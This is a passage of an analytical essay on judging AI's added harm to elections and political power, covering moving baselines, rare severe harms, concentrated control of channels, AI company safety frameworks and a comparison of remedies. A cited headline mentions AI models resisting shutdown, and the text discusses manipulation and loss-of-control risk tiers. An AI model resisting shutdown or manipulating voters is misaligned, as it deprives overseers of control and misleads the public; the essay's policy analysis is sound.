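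Added harm can be important even when the baseline is large, and overlooking this is a common mistake in marginal reasoning, which judges a technology by the harm it adds. Suppose captured television does 1,000 points of harm a year and fake sexual images do 60. If a million euros could prevent either 2 points of harm from television or 15 from the images, it would do more good spent on the images. If it could prevent 15 points from television or 2 from the images, it should go to television. The money should go where it prevents more harm, regardless of which problem is larger, though large problems often offer more opportunities to prevent harm.

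Another mistake is to reset the baseline with every new model. Suppose each of five successive models adds 10 per cent to the harm that was possible with the last. A regulator who approves any model that adds no more than 10 per cent will approve all five, and the possible harm will have grown by 61 per cent.

A fixed starting date avoids this. In its rules on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed date becomes harder to use as years pass, because defences change too and nobody can observe what 2026 would look like with the tools of 2021. The moving baseline is still useful to a company deciding whether to release the fifth model. It cannot undo the first four, so the difference its release makes is the last step, from 146 to 161. A government writing rules for all five companies should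 look at the whole rise.

An average can hide rare but severe harm. If AI adds no harm in 199 out of 200 elections and adds 1,000 points of harm in the other, the average is 5 points per election. A researcher who studies 50 of the 200, chosen at random, has a 75 per cent chance of missing the harmed election. The damage may also be hard to reverse, since a party that wins enough seats can change the rules for the next election.

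Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that the same calculation could be used to justify any fear, and that the established channels also have rare disasters. They are right to ask for a plausible mechanism and a rough probability. There is a plausible mechanism for a company secretly slanting the country's only permitted chatbot, because each step is technically possible, but not for a single forged video persuading ten million loyal voters to switch sides.

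The record of past elections may also be a poor guide to stronger systems, so conclusions about the models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2028. In experiments reported in 2025, chatbots only matched campaign videos, but within a year their successors clearly beat the videos.

Simon and Altay point to a history of the public and institutions overreacting to new technologies, which the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics." People feared that radio would let a few broadcasters manipulate the masses, and later that Photoshop would destroy trust in photographs. Each time, societies learned to live with the technology. Some limits on persuasion, such as the number of hours in a voter's day, also do not depend on the technology.

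This history is a good reason to distrust alarm without evidence. But some of the feared effects were real, since television did move votes in both the United States and Russia. Societies also adapt partly because people raise the alarm, and Simon and Altay acknowledge that the warnings before 2024 may have helped to keep that year's elections calm. Adaptation also takes time. People learned to doubt edited photographs too late to help the women whose faces forgers had already used.

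### AI in the hands of people with power

Estimating AI's effect on each channel separately leaves out what happens when one person controls several channels or already has an audience. In a hypothetical case, the owner of a television station and an unknown critic both use AI to write more persuasive material. The critic also uses it to translate and format posts, which increases the critic's audience tenfold.

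| | Audience without AI | People persuaded without AI (1 per cent) | Audience with AI | People persuaded with AI (1.2 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station owner | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 24,000 |
| Critic | 2,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 240 |

The critic gains far more in proportion than the owner. The owner used to persuade 1,000 people for each one the critic persuaded, and now persuades 100 for each one. But the owner's lead in votes has grown from 19,980 to 23,760. People could therefore cite this table to argue either that AI makes the contest more equal or that it entrenches the powerful.

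Which of them is right depends on what people lacked before AI. AI helps outsiders who lacked skill, staff or protection, such as challengers for American offices and Venezuelan journalists critical of the government. Simon and Altay note that it could also bring good information to linguistic minorities and rural voters whom the main media neglect. But if people lacked reach, data or legal authority, AI mainly helps those who already have them. Large parties can combine official voter lists with data they buy, while small ones often cannot afford to. Similarly, a model that reads a million people's posts is most dangerous when the official using it can cancel their visas.

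Controlling several channels at once can do more harm than the sum of controlling each one alone. Suppose a corrupt minister's secret could come out through a newspaper, a court case or social media, and each fails to expose it half the time, independently of the others. The secret then stays hidden in 12.5 per cent of cases. If AI helps the minister raise one route's failure rate to 80 per cent, the chance of secrecy rises to 20 per cent, a gain of 7.5 points. Three such gains would add up to 22.5 points, but raising all three failure rates at once lifts the chance of secrecy to 51 per cent, a gain of almost 39 points. The combined gain is larger because each route is a backup for the others, as Channel N was in Peru after Montesinos had bought the large channels.

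The sum can also be too high. If the minister already controls all three routes completely, AI adds nothing. This kind of interaction is therefore most dangerous in countries where the powerful control much of public life but not all of it.

Saeri and colleagues also cite the argument that power stays dispersed partly because rulers and companies need other people's labour and consent. A censor's office needs people to read what it screens, and any of them might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Software that replaced them would remove that check. No one has measured this effect, and it would not appear in a study of any one channel.

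### How companies and the European Union use the idea

AI companies have written safety policies that consider how much harm AI adds to the baseline, with different results for persuasion. In the first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's tracked risks that April. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (a test of added harm), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which test persuasion had failed, but the last two are the most likely, because political persuasion is an old practice and usually works slowly. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions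 on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even been made a research category, the framework's term for risks that need further study. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is vaguer than the risk of helping someone build a weapon and hard to test before release. Both have a point, since a laboratory test can show whether a new model persuades better than the last one, though not how many voters it will reach. A company that stops tracking persuasiveness may not notice a sudden improvement.

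The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Without those conditions, companies with such a rule could each use the others' latest release as a new baseline.

Manipulation has since returned through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and a Californian law, covers all four and explicitly mentions election interference. But it sets no graded levels of danger for manipulation,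 describes its approach as "exploratory" and prioritises monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its main framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The threshold remains in version 3.1, which dates from 17 April 2026 according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

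Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its threshold exploratory. Its experiments can estimate what AI adds under test conditions because they randomly assign some participants to a group that uses no AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests how well language models persuade other language models. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but success at persuading a model is weak evidence about persuading voters.

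### Comparing the remedies

Nobody has tested the main remedies side by side. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each channel.

| Remedy | Harm it could prevent | Cost to speech | Useful without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | Small | Low, but falls on harmless uses too | No |
| Platform rules | Large for fake sexual images, uncertain for political lies | Low for rules on fake accounts, high for rules on what is true | Yes, if they cover all tools |
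| Anti-SLAPP laws | Large where legal costs silence critics | Very low, and they protect speech | Yes |
| Independent redistricting | Several seats or more | None | Yes |
| Media ownership limits | Very large where there are few channels | High if the government can abuse them | Yes |
| Data protection | Large for privacy, small for votes | Low if journalism is exempt | Yes |

Labels on AI-made content are popular with legislators but offer weak protection. Most of the AI-made advertisements that researchers found in the American midterms had none. Labels also miss fakes made without AI, and some viewers remain influenced by a video after learning that it is fake. A general labelling rule would also burden the many campaigns that use AI without trying to deceive anyone. Labels mainly help viewers who would otherwise mistake an invented scene for a recording.

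Platforms can act against conduct, such as running thousands of fake accounts or hiding who paid for a post, without deciding whether anyone's opinion is true. Rules against political falsehoods are riskier, because whoever applies them can also remove accurate criticism. Fake sexual images are easier to regulate, because hardly any political argument depends on them and a ban can cover images made with Photoshop as well as AI. But a platform with 48 hours to answer a complaint may still remove lawful pictures to be safe.

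Anti-SLAPP laws work the same way whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote the claim, though a judge who rules quickly may occasionally dismiss a good case. They help less against threat letters, which no court sees, but a critic who knows a weak suit will end quickly has less reason to give in.

Independent redistricting restricts nobody's speech, and the case for it is almost the same with or without AI. But a neutral commission cannot remove the advantage a party gets from where its voters live, and the parties that benefit from the present maps often have to approve the reform.

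Limits on media ownership could stop one person from buying every large channel, and a government could extend them to popular chatbots. They are also the easiest of these remedies to use against critics. Fujimori's government did this in Peru when it used a citizenship rule for media owners against Channel 2. Ownership limits need an independent regulator and courts that can overrule that regulator.

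Data protection laws would probably change few votes, because targeted messages are only slightly more persuasive than good general ones. They do more to limit surveillance and the sale of private information. The details of these laws also matter for free speech, because powerful people in Europe increasingly use them to sue journalists.

When it is unclear how much harm AI adds, remedies that would reduce harm even without AI are the safer choice, but they are not always the better one. For example, an anti-SLAPP law might prevent 20 points of existing harm and a tenth of the harm AI adds, while an AI-specific rule that costs the same might prevent half of the harm AI adds but no existing harm. If AI adds 10 points, the law prevents 21 points and the rule prevents 5. If AI adds 200, the law prevents 40 and the rule prevents 100.

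With these figures, the AI-specific rule has the higher expected benefit if the chance of the large addition exceeds about 21 per cent. Simon and Altay would presumably put the chance below that, while many experts in the Delphi study might put it above. The threshold would be higher if the rule also suppressed lawful speech.
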